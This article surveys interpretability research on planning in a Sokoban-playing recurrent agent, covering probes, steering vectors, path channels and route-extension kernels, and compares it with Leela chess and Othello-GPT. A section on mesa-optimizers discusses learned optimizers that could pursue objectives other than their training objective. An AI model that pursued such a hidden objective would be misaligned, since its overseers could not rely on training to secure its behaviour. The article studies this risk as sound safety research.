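The probe vectors perform best in every row, which is notable because they were trained only to predict behaviour. In the examples shown, the plan that the probe decodes after the intervention also changes to the long route.

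Random vectors, used as a control, sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases in five of the six settings, though some sets worked often and others hardly at all. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to drive the agent off it. When the team left out the "never" vectors and kept only the arrow on the long route, success dropped much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Part of the high score for the agent's path therefore comes from steering the agent away from certain squares. The 200 levels are also variations on 25, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 unrelated levels would.

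Bush and colleagues returned to levels with a corridor that a careless push would seal, this time using 200 of them. The agent solves none of these without thinking steps and most of them with enough. Instead of giving it extra steps, the team added vectors to its memory that represented part of the solution, either the agent's step into the corridor or the push that moves the first box out of the way. With suitable layers and strengths, the agent then solved levels it otherwise always failed. In layer 2, the vectors for the agent's step worked well, but those for the box push did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box-push vectors were more effective. Random damage can easily make an agent worse but would not often produce a correct solution, so this is the clearest sign that the vectors carry the content of a plan.

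### Harder levels, weaker steering

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that hand-made levels with two obvious options are an easy test. They intervened on about 24,000 positions from the hard set, and used a more exact method. Bush and colleagues add the whole weight vector whatever the memory contains. The other method adds just enough to bring the probe's logit up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p)

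Here h is the activations and p is the probe's weight vector. With the toy probe p = (1, 0.5) and activations h = (−1, 1), the logit is −0.5. Adding p gives (0, 1.5) and a logit of 0.75. For α = 3, the formula adds 3.5 × (0.8, 0.4), which gives (1.8, 2.4) and a logit of exactly 3. The team also set the logits for the competing directions to zero.

They counted an intervention as successful if the agent's action changed accordingly:

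| Probe used | F1 | Success, average | Success, best of three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent's direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Changing the planned push worked about half the time, even on levels that a greedy player can't solve. The other probes predict behaviour fairly well, but intervening with them barely changes it.

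The team noticed that the agent tended to ignore an altered push when it would leave a box stuck. To allow for this, they tried all three alternative directions, and the last column gives the best case, which counts a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. But three independent attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time if each had a 49.3% chance, and 20% of the time if each had a 7.1% chance. The best-case figures are close to these, so they add little support to the explanation about stuck boxes.

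Bush and colleagues steered the agent's own path almost perfectly, while Taufeeque and colleagues could hardly steer it at all. These results seem to contradict each other, but the interventions differed. Bush and colleagues changed many squares along a route at every step, on levels where the only real choice was which way to walk. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, so the rest of the plan still conflicted with the change. They did get the agent to follow the directions they imposed on a simple level with two equally good routes. They suggest that the planned box pushes take priority over the agent's path. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually dropped the imposed plan if a better one was available.

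### Do the plan and the planning behaviour appear together?

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy because the probe labels depend on its behavior. They then measured how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without. This gain correlated strongly with how well the probes scored on the copy's memory. Copies whose decoded plans improved during the thinking steps also solved more levels with them.

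The planning account predicts this link, but many abilities improve together early in training, and any two of them would correlate across these copies. Showing that one depends on the other would require an intervention during training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of their agent's much longer training.

### Other networks, larger boards and another game

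A network doesn't seem to need recurrence to represent a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, which has to work everything out again from the board at each move. A probe that read all its layers predicted box pushes with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the DRC agent's score. Probes on single layers reached at most 63.9%, so different layers may hold different parts of the plan. These results show that the ResNet holds information about its box pushes, but not that it acts on that information. As expected, the plan didn't improve from one move to the next, and the ResNet solved 59% of medium levels, while the DRC agent solved 77%. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, and in DRC agents with nine layers and one tick or one layer and nine ticks.

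Taufeeque and colleagues extended their DRC agent to boards of any size by replacing its final part, which accepts only one board size, with simple probes that read the next move from the memory. They did not retrain the rest, and the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions. It solved long zigzag levels up to 15×15 squares but failed on all larger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it had. So the procedure carries over, within limits, to boards that the agent could not have memorised.

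The only test outside Sokoban is Mini PacMan, a small maze game in which ghosts chase the player, who collects food. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a DRC agent plans there too, but their probing results for this game are preliminary. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment. Sokoban suits the DRC design unusually well because the boxes stay on a grid that matches the network's memory square for square, and a route can be written as one arrow per square.

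## How does the Sokoban network build and revise its plan?

A probe can read a plan from an agent's memory without showing how the network produced it. To learn how, four of the seven researchers from the 2024 Sokoban study, Taufeeque, Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso, examined the weights (trained parameters) of their DRC(3,3) agent. It has 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2 language model. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a procedure that extends routes from boxes and targets until they meet, cuts back routes that run into walls, and lets the remaining ones compete.

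### Ninety-six channels

One of the 32 values that each layer holds per square, taken across the whole board, is a channel. The agent's three layers therefore have 96 channels, and researchers can draw each one as a picture of the board. The team labelled the channels of the hidden state, the output that each layer passes on after a tick:

hidden value = o × tanh(cell value)

Tanh squeezes the cell state's value into the range from −1 to 1. The gate o, also between −1 and 1, sets how much of that value the layer passes on and with which sign. The hidden state matters more than the cell state. The agent solved 21% fewer levels when the team replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, and no levels when they did the same to the hidden state.

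In a path channel, a strong value on a square means that a box standing there will get pushed in the channel's direction, or that the agent will leave the square in that direction. Some channels use negative values for this instead of positive ones, and in many the picture sits a square away from its proper place. The team inspected every channel by eye and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What a strong value marks |
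|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a square that a box will leave in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | a square that the agent will leave in one particular direction |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Combined plan | 29 | future moves in several directions at once |
| Entity | 8 | targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's values with a linear formula from five facts about the present board and twelve about the agent's future moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had a 66% correlation with the real values, compared with 21% when the formula used only the present board. For the agent's own channels, the correlation was 51% with future moves and 13% without them. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, since simple yes-or-no facts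 can't capture a route that is still growing or one that the network has rejected. Including future moves also raised the correlation for the 21 unlabelled channels from 16% to 40%. The researchers describe these channels as having no clear meaning and not being very useful, but some of them apparently hold a faint or mixed version of the plan.

The team next tested whether the agent relies on the path channels. On medium levels, they replaced one group of channels' activations with values cached from a single step, which should erase anything the group had carried over from earlier steps. They compared the effect of doing this to 59 planning channels, the same number as the box, agent and combined channels in the inventory, with the effect of doing it to the other 37.

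| Channels replaced | Drop in levels solved | Levels still solved (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The 59 planning channels | 57.6% | 32% |
| A random 37 of those 59 | 41.3% | 45% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% | 69% |

The drops are relative, and the last column applies them to the agent's usual success rate of 76.6%. The two groups of 37 channels are the fairest to compare because they are the same size, and replacing the planning channels lowered the success rate about four times as much as replacing the others. An agent without its stored plan still solves about a third of the levels, presumably because it can work out a new short plan from the board at each move. Replacing the other 37 channels also lowered the success rate, so the plan is not stored only in the channels that the team labelled as planning.

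### Growing routes from both ends

The network carries out this procedure with convolution kernels. In a convolution, the new value at each square is a weighted sum of the values at that square and its neighbours, with the same weights used everywhere on the board. The table of weights is called the kernel, and in the DRC agent's memory it covers a 3×3 patch.

In a channel for pushes to the right, a forward plan extension kernel has a large weight on the left neighbour, so a strong value spreads one square to the right each time the network applies the kernel. This encodes the simplest guess, that a box pushed to the right will keep going. A backward plan extension kernel has its large weight on the right neighbour, so strong values spread to the left. The reasoning is that if a push to the right from the square to the right leads to a target, then so does a push to the right from this one.

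The network starts its routes as it reads in the board, which it receives as a tiny colour image. Its first kernels detect boxes and targets a few squares away. They activate squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction, and squares from which a push in that direction would lead to a target. This explains how plans grow from boxes and targets at the same time, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from decoded examples.

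Other kernels pass a value from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

These patterns are clearest in averaged kernels. The team also plotted the individual kernels that connect channels for downward pushes and acknowledged that most of them don't show the ideal pattern. The averages describe the mechanism's overall behavior well, but the network distributes the computation across many irregular parts.

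### Two routes on a small board

A reader can follow the procedure by hand on a nine-square board. A box stands on A, the target is I, and the middle square is a wall. The agent can stand on open floor above and to the left of the board to push the box, and there is a wall below and to the right.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (box) | B | C |
| D | wall | F |
| G | H | I (target) |

The box can go down twice and then right twice, through D, G and H, or right twice and then down twice, through B, C and F. Each route takes four pushes. Suppose that the first kernels give "down" on A a value of 0.60 and "right" on A a value of 0.50. They also mark H with "right" and F with "down", because a push from either square puts the box on the target. At each later tick, every chain grows by one square. The two directions on A also compete, according to a made-up rule:

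new value = 1.5 × own value − 0.5 × rival's value

| Tick | Route that starts down | Route that starts right | "Down" on A | "Right" on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, H | A, F | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A, D, G, H | A, B, C, F | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 3 | complete | complete | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 4 | complete | complete | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 5 | complete | fading | 1.35 | −0.25 |

Both routes are complete at tick 2, because each chain from the box has met a chain from the target. The gap between the two directions on A doubles at every tick, so a small initial advantage decides the outcome. The real network keeps its values between −1 and 1, but the effect is the same. Once "right" on A turns negative, the forward kernels carry the negative value to B and beyond, which erases the rest of that route.

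The researchers call this winner-takes-all. They built a level with two equally good routes. Both routes started with similar activations, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within the first two steps. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This corresponds to deleting the rival's term in the toy rule, which lets both values grow. The experiment is good evidence that the network uses these connections to choose between routes, though it covers one level that the team designed for the purpose.

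### Cutting back a blocked route

On their own, the extension kernels would continue routes through walls and past targets. The network prevents this with negative contributions at walls, at targets and next to boxes, which cancel the value the kernels would otherwise place there. These contributions come directly from the input or from the entity channels.

The network also uses these negative values to revise plans. Suppose H is a wall. The route that starts down is then blocked at G, where it should turn right. "Right" on G turns negative, and the backward kernels carry the negative value to D and then to A, where it weakens "down". The route that starts right can then recover, even though the competition may already have suppressed it. The team compares this pruning to backtracking, in which a conventional search program gives up on a line and returns to an earlier choice. A conventional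 program usually returns to a stored position, while the DRC agent erases the failed route square by square, using the kernels that built it.

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows one route retreating from a wall in this way. When the researchers removed the negative activations, the agent ignored the wall. They also tested the mechanism on many cases by flipping a negative value to a positive one of the same size. The neighbouring part of the route then kept its strength in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels.

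The network's short-term channels mark moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and its long-term channels mark moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will pass over a square soon and another will cross it later in a different direction, the short-term channels can hold the first push while the long-term channels hold the second. After the first push, the second moves to the short-term channels. Directions compete directly only in the short-term channels, so a route for later doesn't suppress one that the agent needs now. Negative values in these channels therefore often come from this competition, or from rules of thumb that keep boxes from getting stuck, and the team suggests that this is why flipping them had less consistent effects. This is plausible, but the team did not repeat the test without those cases.

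### From the box's route to the agent's move

The plan must include a path for the agent as well as a route for each box. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so the network has kernels that copy a "box down" value one square up into an "agent down" channel. The agent channels also have extension kernels, which connect the agent's position to the square where pushing starts. The extension stops at boxes and at the agent's own square.

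Four further channels, one per direction, pick out the agent's moves over the next few steps. The network takes the strongest value from each of these and copies it to every square of a channel. The final part of the network uses these copied values to compute the move probabilities. Much of the agent's path is copied from the box's route, which fits the earlier finding that, on hard levels, steering the box pushes affected behaviour more than steering the agent's own path.

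### Longer boards

The kernels also explain why the agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15 squares. A route's activation weakens as the route gets longer, and in the largest levels it fades after about 10 to 15 squares. The agent trained only on 10×10 boards, including the outer wall, so training never required stronger kernels.

As a rough illustration, if each extension passed on 85% of the previous value, about 9% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the factor to 1.02, and the value would no longer fade. When the team multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. It also solved another kind of level at 40×40, which it had previously solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30.

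On still larger boards, the routes faded again, and stronger scaling caused a different failure. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for a 40×40 level became a loop that the network could no longer prune, while the values on other squares changed chaotically. Extension and pruning have to stay in balance, and training had balanced them for small boards. The successful intervention is still strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used their account to predict which change would repair a failure. Scaling all the weights or only the path channels' kernels also worked less well.

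A reader of the team's 2024 post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, had asked whether the agent could skip over a long hallway with no decisions in it, or whether the extra squares would interfere with planning. The kernels suggest that it can't skip them, because it has to extend the route through every square, and each one takes time and weakens the extension. This agrees with the corridor tests by Bush and colleagues, in which longer corridors required more thinking steps.

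### Do other training runs produce the same procedure?

The researchers trained four more DRC(3,3) agents from different random starts. They labelled the channels automatically rather than by hand, according to how well each one predicted future moves. The five agents had between 28 and 38 box and agent channels, averaging 34. All of them had short-term and long-term channels, and kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards. Most also had the pattern of weights that makes directions compete.

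The automatic labels are less reliable than the ones made by hand. On the original agent, they matched the hand labels with an F1 of 73.7%. Both methods counted 38 box and agent channels in that agent, including those for the next action, but the automatic method assigned 31 to boxes and 7 to the agent, compared with 20 and 18 by hand. Box and agent channels are easy to confuse because the agent and the box move in the same direction during a push. The replication therefore supports the general design better than the exact counts. All five agents also share one architecture and play the same game, and the team notes that a transformer or another kind of network might learn something different.

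They also looked at when the competition between directions appeared in training, using the measure

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight connecting a direction's channels to each other and "cross" is the average weight connecting different directions. The measure jumped from −1 to +1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. This is less dramatic than it looks. The measure equals +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, whether the weights are 0.01 and −0.01 or 0.5 and −0.2. The jump shows when the signs settled, while the weights themselves kept growing afterwards. The timing does fit the 2024 finding that most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared early in training.

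### Does it contain a model of the game and a value function?

A search program usually needs a way to represent positions, a transition model that gives the result of each action, a rule for choosing what to explore, and a value function that picks the best plan. The team argues that the network has a counterpart to each. The claims about the transition model and value function are the most contentious.

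The extension kernels encode the fact that a Sokoban box pushed in any of the four directions moves one square that way. The agent learned this from reward alone. A conventional program's transition model takes a whole position and an action and returns the whole position that follows. The kernels handle the route of only one box at a time, and they don't produce a new board on which the moved box might block another. The abstract's description, "part of a learned transition model", is therefore accurate.

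According to the researchers, the strength of the path activations serves as the value function. Values spread along a route, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the direction with the strongest activation. To find out what the strength measures, the researchers started the agent's memory with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one, because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route.

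The network favours routes that connect soon and strongly, and doesn't measure their length. In normal play, routes grow at about one square per convolution, so a shorter route usually connects first, and the agent usually takes it. The agent therefore behaves much as if its path activations represented the penalty that training attached to each step, although they don't.

An ordinary value function predicts how much reward will follow, whereas the path activations only rank routes and also serve as the plan. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues call this "sort of a value function", which is about right. In 2024, they had found no sign of such scores and doubted that the agent searches. The newer experiments show that the network holds two routes in memory at once, and the difference in their strength decides between them.

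### Is the network a learned optimizer?

The strongest claim in the 2025 paper is that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. Most of the networks it produces, such as image classifiers, do not optimize anything themselves. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with networks that do. Such a network could pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on, and safety properties of the training process might not carry over to it.

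*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by its internal workings. A system counts if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this a mechanistic definition and contrasted it with approaches such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. By Hubinger's standard, showing that a Sokoban agent is an optimizer requires finding the search and the objective inside it, not just observing that it plays well.

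The researchers believe that the network both searches for a plan and has something like an objective of its own. It generates possible routes, keeps more than one active for a time, removes those that fail, and chooses among the rest by strength. The experiment with the two unfinished routes showed that its criterion for choosing differs from the training reward, a difference the researchers describe as benign. They distinguish their result from earlier work, which argued that transformers are mesa-optimizers because they carry out linear regression on the examples in their input. They call that earlier result "hardly agentic", whereas the Sokoban network chooses actions that change its environment.

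Readers debated the label when the team first used it, in the 2024 post. The evidence then was mainly that the agent benefits from extra time. One reader pointed out that the definition requires internal search and asked whether the agent might use the time for something simpler, such as extracting more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network would. Another called the agent one of the best examples of a mesa-optimizer, and the reply agreed only that it was a really good candidate. A third thought the agent might plan without behaving as a utility maximizer, a system that consistently chooses whatever best serves a single measure of value.

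The study of the weights answers much of the first objection by showing that the network uses the additional ticks to extend routes, prune them and choose between them. Each of these steps can be described as feature extraction, since a path channel is a feature that the network computes with local rules. The steps can also be search, as long as the features represent alternative routes and the network selects between them. The third objection relies on a stricter requirement than the 2019 definition, since a system can search for plans by a fixed criterion without being consistent in everything it does.

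The requirement for an explicit objective is harder to meet. No separate part of the network appears to score routes. The researchers attribute the preference for shorter routes entirely to the extension kernels, which determine how fast routes spread, so this preference is implicit. The path activations are explicit numbers, and the network does compare them, but they are hard to separate from the plans they are supposed to evaluate. Whether the agent qualifies therefore depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". The choice of the 13-square route is ambiguous for the same reason. It could reflect the network's own objective, or it could be a shortcut failing in an artificial situation that never arose in training.

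An earlier result from the same organisation, FAR AI, shows how little a network must do to count as a learned optimizer on a loose reading of the term. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network that solves mazes by marking every dead end until only the path between two points remains. The author calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its narrow range of goals makes it of little use for studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban agent does considerably more, since it weighs rival routes and revises its choice, but its range of goals is also narrow because all its known planning machinery serves to move boxes to targets.

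The known mechanisms also don't explain much of what makes Sokoban difficult. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to a second, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers can't yet explain how or when it decides to switch. In some levels, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle changes which plan the network picks, in ways that don't follow the best solution. Finding a route for one box is a fairly simple search, and the hard part is ordering the boxes so that none blocks the rest. If the agent compares different orders, the case for calling it a learned optimizer will be much stronger. If it uses fixed habits for the order and searches only for routes, the label fits one component better than the whole agent.

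## Are the future moves represented as the network's own?

Probes can decode future moves from a network's internal state, such as "rook to h4" from Leela's activations or "a box will leave this square to the left" from a Sokoban agent's memory. What the probe decodes may be a fact about the game, like a pinned knight or a blocked corridor, or a fact about the network, namely what it is going to do. In a system that plays well, the move the position favors and the move the network will make are usually the same, so the informative cases are those where they differ.

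### Four readings of a decoded move

A future move that researchers decode from a network could be any of these:

| Reading | What settles whether it is right |
|---|---|
| The best move | the rules and the position |
| The network's own move | what this network plays without help |
| The engine's move | what the network plays together with its external search |
| The common move | what any competent player would choose |

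Suppose a chess network tends to overlook long bishop retreats, and on its next turn it would push a pawn when such a retreat would win. The engine, which combines the network with search, may well find the retreat after a few hundred simulations, and a club player may prefer an obvious capture. If the network's activations represent the retreat, they encode a fact about chess, because self-prediction would require them to represent the pawn push.

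Leela's solved puzzles don't distinguish between the first two readings, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the network finds the best move throughout the line. The engine presumably plays the same moves, since they win and its search starts from the network's move probabilities. The common move differs only if the small comparison network, a very weak player that rates the winning moves as unlikely, counts as competent.

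In Sokoban, the labels that Bush and colleagues used record the agent's own moves, including its mistakes, but that doesn't make the stored information a self-prediction. An agent that solves most of its levels mostly plays well, so a probe that detects good pushes will match its behaviour on most squares. Predicting good play and predicting the agent's own moves give different results only where the agent errs or where good play allows more than one move.

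*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes such a choice in the level with two equally good routes for one box. The network settles on the route that starts down because its weights make the "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the "right" channels. The stored route therefore reflects a fact about this network rather than about Sokoban, and an agent from another training run might go right. This is the best evidence that a decoded plan is the network's own. But the route matches the later behaviour because it causes that behaviour. When Bush and colleagues changed the stored route, the agent took the new one, whereas changing a forecast would not have changed the event it predicted. So the network can prefer "down" without representing that preference.

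### A winning line that the network doesn't enter

In a forgotten puzzle, Leela's network ranks a winning move first at a middle layer and then drops it, but often still represents the third move of the winning line. That third move would be a poor forecast of the network's own play. In one mate in two from Sandmann and colleagues, the network gives the winning first move a probability of 5.8%. If it sampled its moves from these probabilities, it would reach the position before the mating move in at most one game in seventeen. If it always played its most probable move, it would never reach that position.

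The decoded move is still the best one, and it is also part of the line the engine would enter, since its search nearly always finds these wins. If the search counts as part of the system, the decoded move is therefore a good prediction of what the system does.

The results also allow a conditional reading, such as "after the knight move, this network plays the rook move". Sandmann and colleagues selected the puzzles so that the network would find the rest if somebody else made the first move. The probe is conditional too, since it uses the landing square of the first move to find that of the third. In solved puzzles that first move is the network's own output, but in forgotten puzzles the network outputs a different move, so the experimenters presumably supplied the winning one.

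The rule that guarantees this conditional reading also means the data can't be used to test it. In both sets of puzzles, the best third move is the one the network would choose in that position. A test would need puzzles where the network plays the right first move and then a wrong third one, but the filters remove those.

The override also comes late, often in the last step, while the look-ahead information has its effect mostly in layers 10 to 12. If those layers took account of the network's own eventual choice, something in them would have to reflect the last layer's preference for safe moves, and the experiments showed no sign of this. When the network is about to reject a line, head L12H12 still transmits information about the line's third move, much as it does in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing the one weight between the two landing squares has a larger effect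 than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Training gave the network little reason to represent its own errors. Jenner and colleagues explain in their appendix that this version of Leela learned from searches that an earlier model had run. Its policy target was the move choice from those searches, which didn't depend on its own mistakes during training. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the policy read just before the last layer is closer to the search's visit counts than the final policy is.

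### Plans on a board with no agent

Bush and colleagues also gave their Sokoban network boards with walls, boxes and targets but no agent. It had never trained on such boards, and none of its actions could change them. They call the result "blind planning". In all five examples they show, the network formed routes connecting boxes to targets over the first six steps.

No box on such a board will ever move, so the correct label for every square is "never", and these arrows would all be wrong as predictions of what the agent will do. A simpler and better-fitting description is that the network works out how boxes could reach targets whenever a board contains both. Bush and colleagues similarly treat the examples as evidence of a search for ways to connect boxes with targets.

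The study of the weights suggests how this could happen. In the network it examined, the kernels that start a route respond to boxes and targets as well as to the agent, so routes can form without an agent. The agent's position becomes essential later, when the network picks its next move. One channel marks the agent's square at the first tick of each move, which helps the next-action channels pick out the direction stored on that square. With no agent on the board, these channels would have no direction to select. The two studies examined different networks of the same design, and the weight study did not cover empty boards, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

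In some of these levels the network later stopped representing any plan, which Bush and colleagues call an unexplained curiosity. They don't report how often this happens, so it is weak evidence. The network may have detected the agent's absence, since "no pushes" is the right prediction when nobody is there to push, but then it should have dropped its plan in all of these levels. A more mundane explanation is that the activations drift when the same unfamiliar image is repeated step after step.

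Blind planning doesn't show that the plans in ordinary levels are also impersonal. An agent was always present during training, so a route that a box could take never conflicted with a route that the agent would push it along, and training didn't reward the network for distinguishing the two.

### Boxes first, agent second

A box's route is a fact about an object, while the agent's path is about the network's own movements. If the plan were mainly a self-prediction, one would expect the agent's path to be at least as prominent. The evidence mostly points the other way:

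| Measure | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Channels devoted to it, by hand labels | 20 | 10 |
| Success when steering with these channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Success when steering with a probe | 82.5% | 20.7% |

The steering figures come from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which changed the activations at 10,000 positions and counted a success if this made the agent take any chosen alternative to its original action. The paper attributes the agent channels' low score to the test including moments when the agent is pushing a box, when these channels don't affect its behaviour. If the channels always worked while the agent was walking and never while it was pushing, 53.2% would be the share of steps on which it walks. The true effect of the agent channels is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

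The gap between the last two rows matters for interpreting any probe of future behaviour. The team's explanation is that earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the agent's movements. A probe trained to predict an agent's later actions will use any information that predicts them, whether or not the agent's choice depends on that information.

The mistakes in the decoded plans support the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues found that they were mostly in the agent's path between pushes. Typically a few arrows were wrong but the overall shape was right. They concluded that the agent mainly plans routes for boxes and adds its own movements where needed. Their 18 examples came from moments when at least one layer held a complete, correct plan, so mistakes are probably more common than the examples suggest.

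The lower scores for the agent's path may also be due to the label format, rather than to the network representing the agent's movements less well. Each square's label holds one arrow, for the next visit only. A box usually passes over a square once, but the agent may cross it many times, so the labels can leave out part of its path.

### A route without a timetable

A natural way for the agent to predict its own behavior would be to store a list of its coming moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues tested for such a list by training probes to predict the agent's actions up to ten steps ahead. Each probe read a layer's memory for the whole board at once and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the small probe that reads box pushes. These larger probes did only slightly better than equivalent probes on the raw board, and the team concluded that the agent doesn't plan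 by storing such a list.

The nine-square board used earlier to illustrate the kernels shows why such a probe struggles. The box on A has to go down through D to G and then right through H to I. The agent starts above A, and its actions are:

| Step | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | pushes the box from A to D |
| 2 | down | pushes the box from D to G |
| 3 | left | walks off the board's left edge |
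| 4 | down | stands to the left of the box |
| 5 | right | pushes the box from G to H |
| 6 | right | pushes the box from H to I |

The stored route for the box is "down" on A and D and "right" on G and H. Steps 3 and 4 don't appear in it. To predict the action three steps ahead, a probe would have to locate the agent, follow the arrows, account for the detour and count the steps. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't trace a path. The information may still be available to the network even though the probe fails, but it is stored by location, not by time.

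Only the agent's next action has its own channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that these channels predict the next move almost perfectly but are of little use for predicting later ones. Changing them redirected the agent in about 99% of cases.

A plan stored by location doesn't record when each move will happen. If the agent stood still for one step at the start, every entry in a list of moves ordered by time would shift by one, but the arrows would stay the same. After each push, kernels that detect the new positions of the agent and the boxes on the board cancel the arrow for the step just taken. As described, this mechanism doesn't need a record that the agent has acted, so it should cancel the arrow in the same way if something else had moved the box.

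### "Player" and "opponent"

Chess networks have something that looks like a first-person point of view, which comes from the way people feed them positions. Leela's input has twelve grids of yes-or-no values, one for each kind of piece on each side. The sides are "player" (the side to move) and "opponent", and the board is turned so that the player's pieces always start at the same edge. With this side-relative encoding, a white pawn on e4 with White to move produces the same input as a black pawn on e5 with Black to move, if the rest of the board matches too. The designers did this so that the network wouldn't have to learn separately that the rules treat both colours alike.

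The encoding determines which pieces can move now, which threats come from the other side, and which side's victory the value output refers to. It doesn't identify the player, so the input is the same whether the position comes from the network's own game, a game between two grandmasters, or a textbook.

During a search, the label "player" switches sides because it refers to whichever side is to move. Suppose the engine is playing White against Stockfish and is evaluating a knight move. The search makes that move on its internal board and passes the resulting position to the network. Black is now to move, so "player" refers to Stockfish's side, and the network assigns probabilities to Stockfish's replies just as it did to the engine's own moves.

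When the network plays without a search, "player" always refers to the side it is choosing for, which could support the first-person reading. But this depends on how people use the network and makes no difference to the activations. Self-play also blurs the distinction between self and other, since one system makes the moves for both sides. A network trained this way can learn a single set of expectations for "player" and "opponent", without learning how it differs from anyone else.

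The network normally also receives the game's earlier positions, the only part of its input that could hint at who is playing. This history made little difference to the output in most positions but changed it a lot in some, for reasons Jenner and colleagues couldn't identify. They retrained their copy of the network to do without the history, and it plays no worse, so its look-ahead doesn't depend on knowing how the game reached the current position.

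Leela's designers supplied this frame, but Othello-GPT learned it in training. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained to predict legal next moves in Othello from the list of earlier moves, without a picture of the board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. Earlier work had found that a linear probe read the colours on the board badly, while a more complex probe read them well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe works well if its labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

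A toy version shows why. Suppose one activation is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player to move, and −1 when it belongs to the other player. A black disc that stays put then produces the following:

| Turn | Activation | Label "black" | Label "mine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to move | +1 | yes | yes |
| White to move | −1 | yes | no |
| Black to move | +1 | yes | yes |

A linear probe for "black" fails because no single weight gives a positive score in all three rows, while a weight of 1 is enough for "mine". Nanda and colleagues also changed activations along the directions they had found, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

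Othello-GPT's "mine" means only "belonging to whoever moves next", and there are strong reasons unrelated to a self why training would produce it. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that works relative to the side to move needs one set of calculations instead of two. Othello-GPT also predicts both players' moves, and because it trained on randomly generated games, it doesn't learn to favor either side winning.

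### Mistakes and pauses

A network that represented its own upcoming errors or delays would be stronger evidence of self-prediction. No published study of these networks appears to have tested for this directly, although several results come close.

The reported probe scores for Sokoban average over all positions. A separate score for positions just before a fatal push would be more informative, though even a high one would be ambiguous. An agent that doesn't notice that a push seals a corridor will plan the push and then make it. The plan predicts the move correctly, but nothing marks it as an error. Bush and colleagues see most wrong arrows as intermediate stages of planning, because later steps almost always correct them. If so, these arrows are errors in the plan, not forecasts of errors in the agent's behaviour.

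Forgotten puzzles come closer to the right test, because the network represents a good line but plays a worse move. Researchers can decode the good line, but nobody seems to have looked for the continuation of the quiet move that the network actually plays. That continuation would be hard to decode, since a quiet move usually leaves the opponent many replies.

The value output might anticipate errors in a more limited sense. In a Sokoban agent, it learns to estimate the reward that the agent's own play will bring, so it should give lower estimates to levels on which the agent often fails. That would make it a prediction of this agent's performance, though only as a single number that doesn't identify the mistake. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the estimated chance of winning is low but rises sharply once somebody plays the right move, which suggests that the network hadn't detected the win,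 not that it expected to miss it. Leela's value output also learned from games in which a search chose the moves, and a search finds these wins almost every time, so the low estimate is wrong as a forecast of such games.

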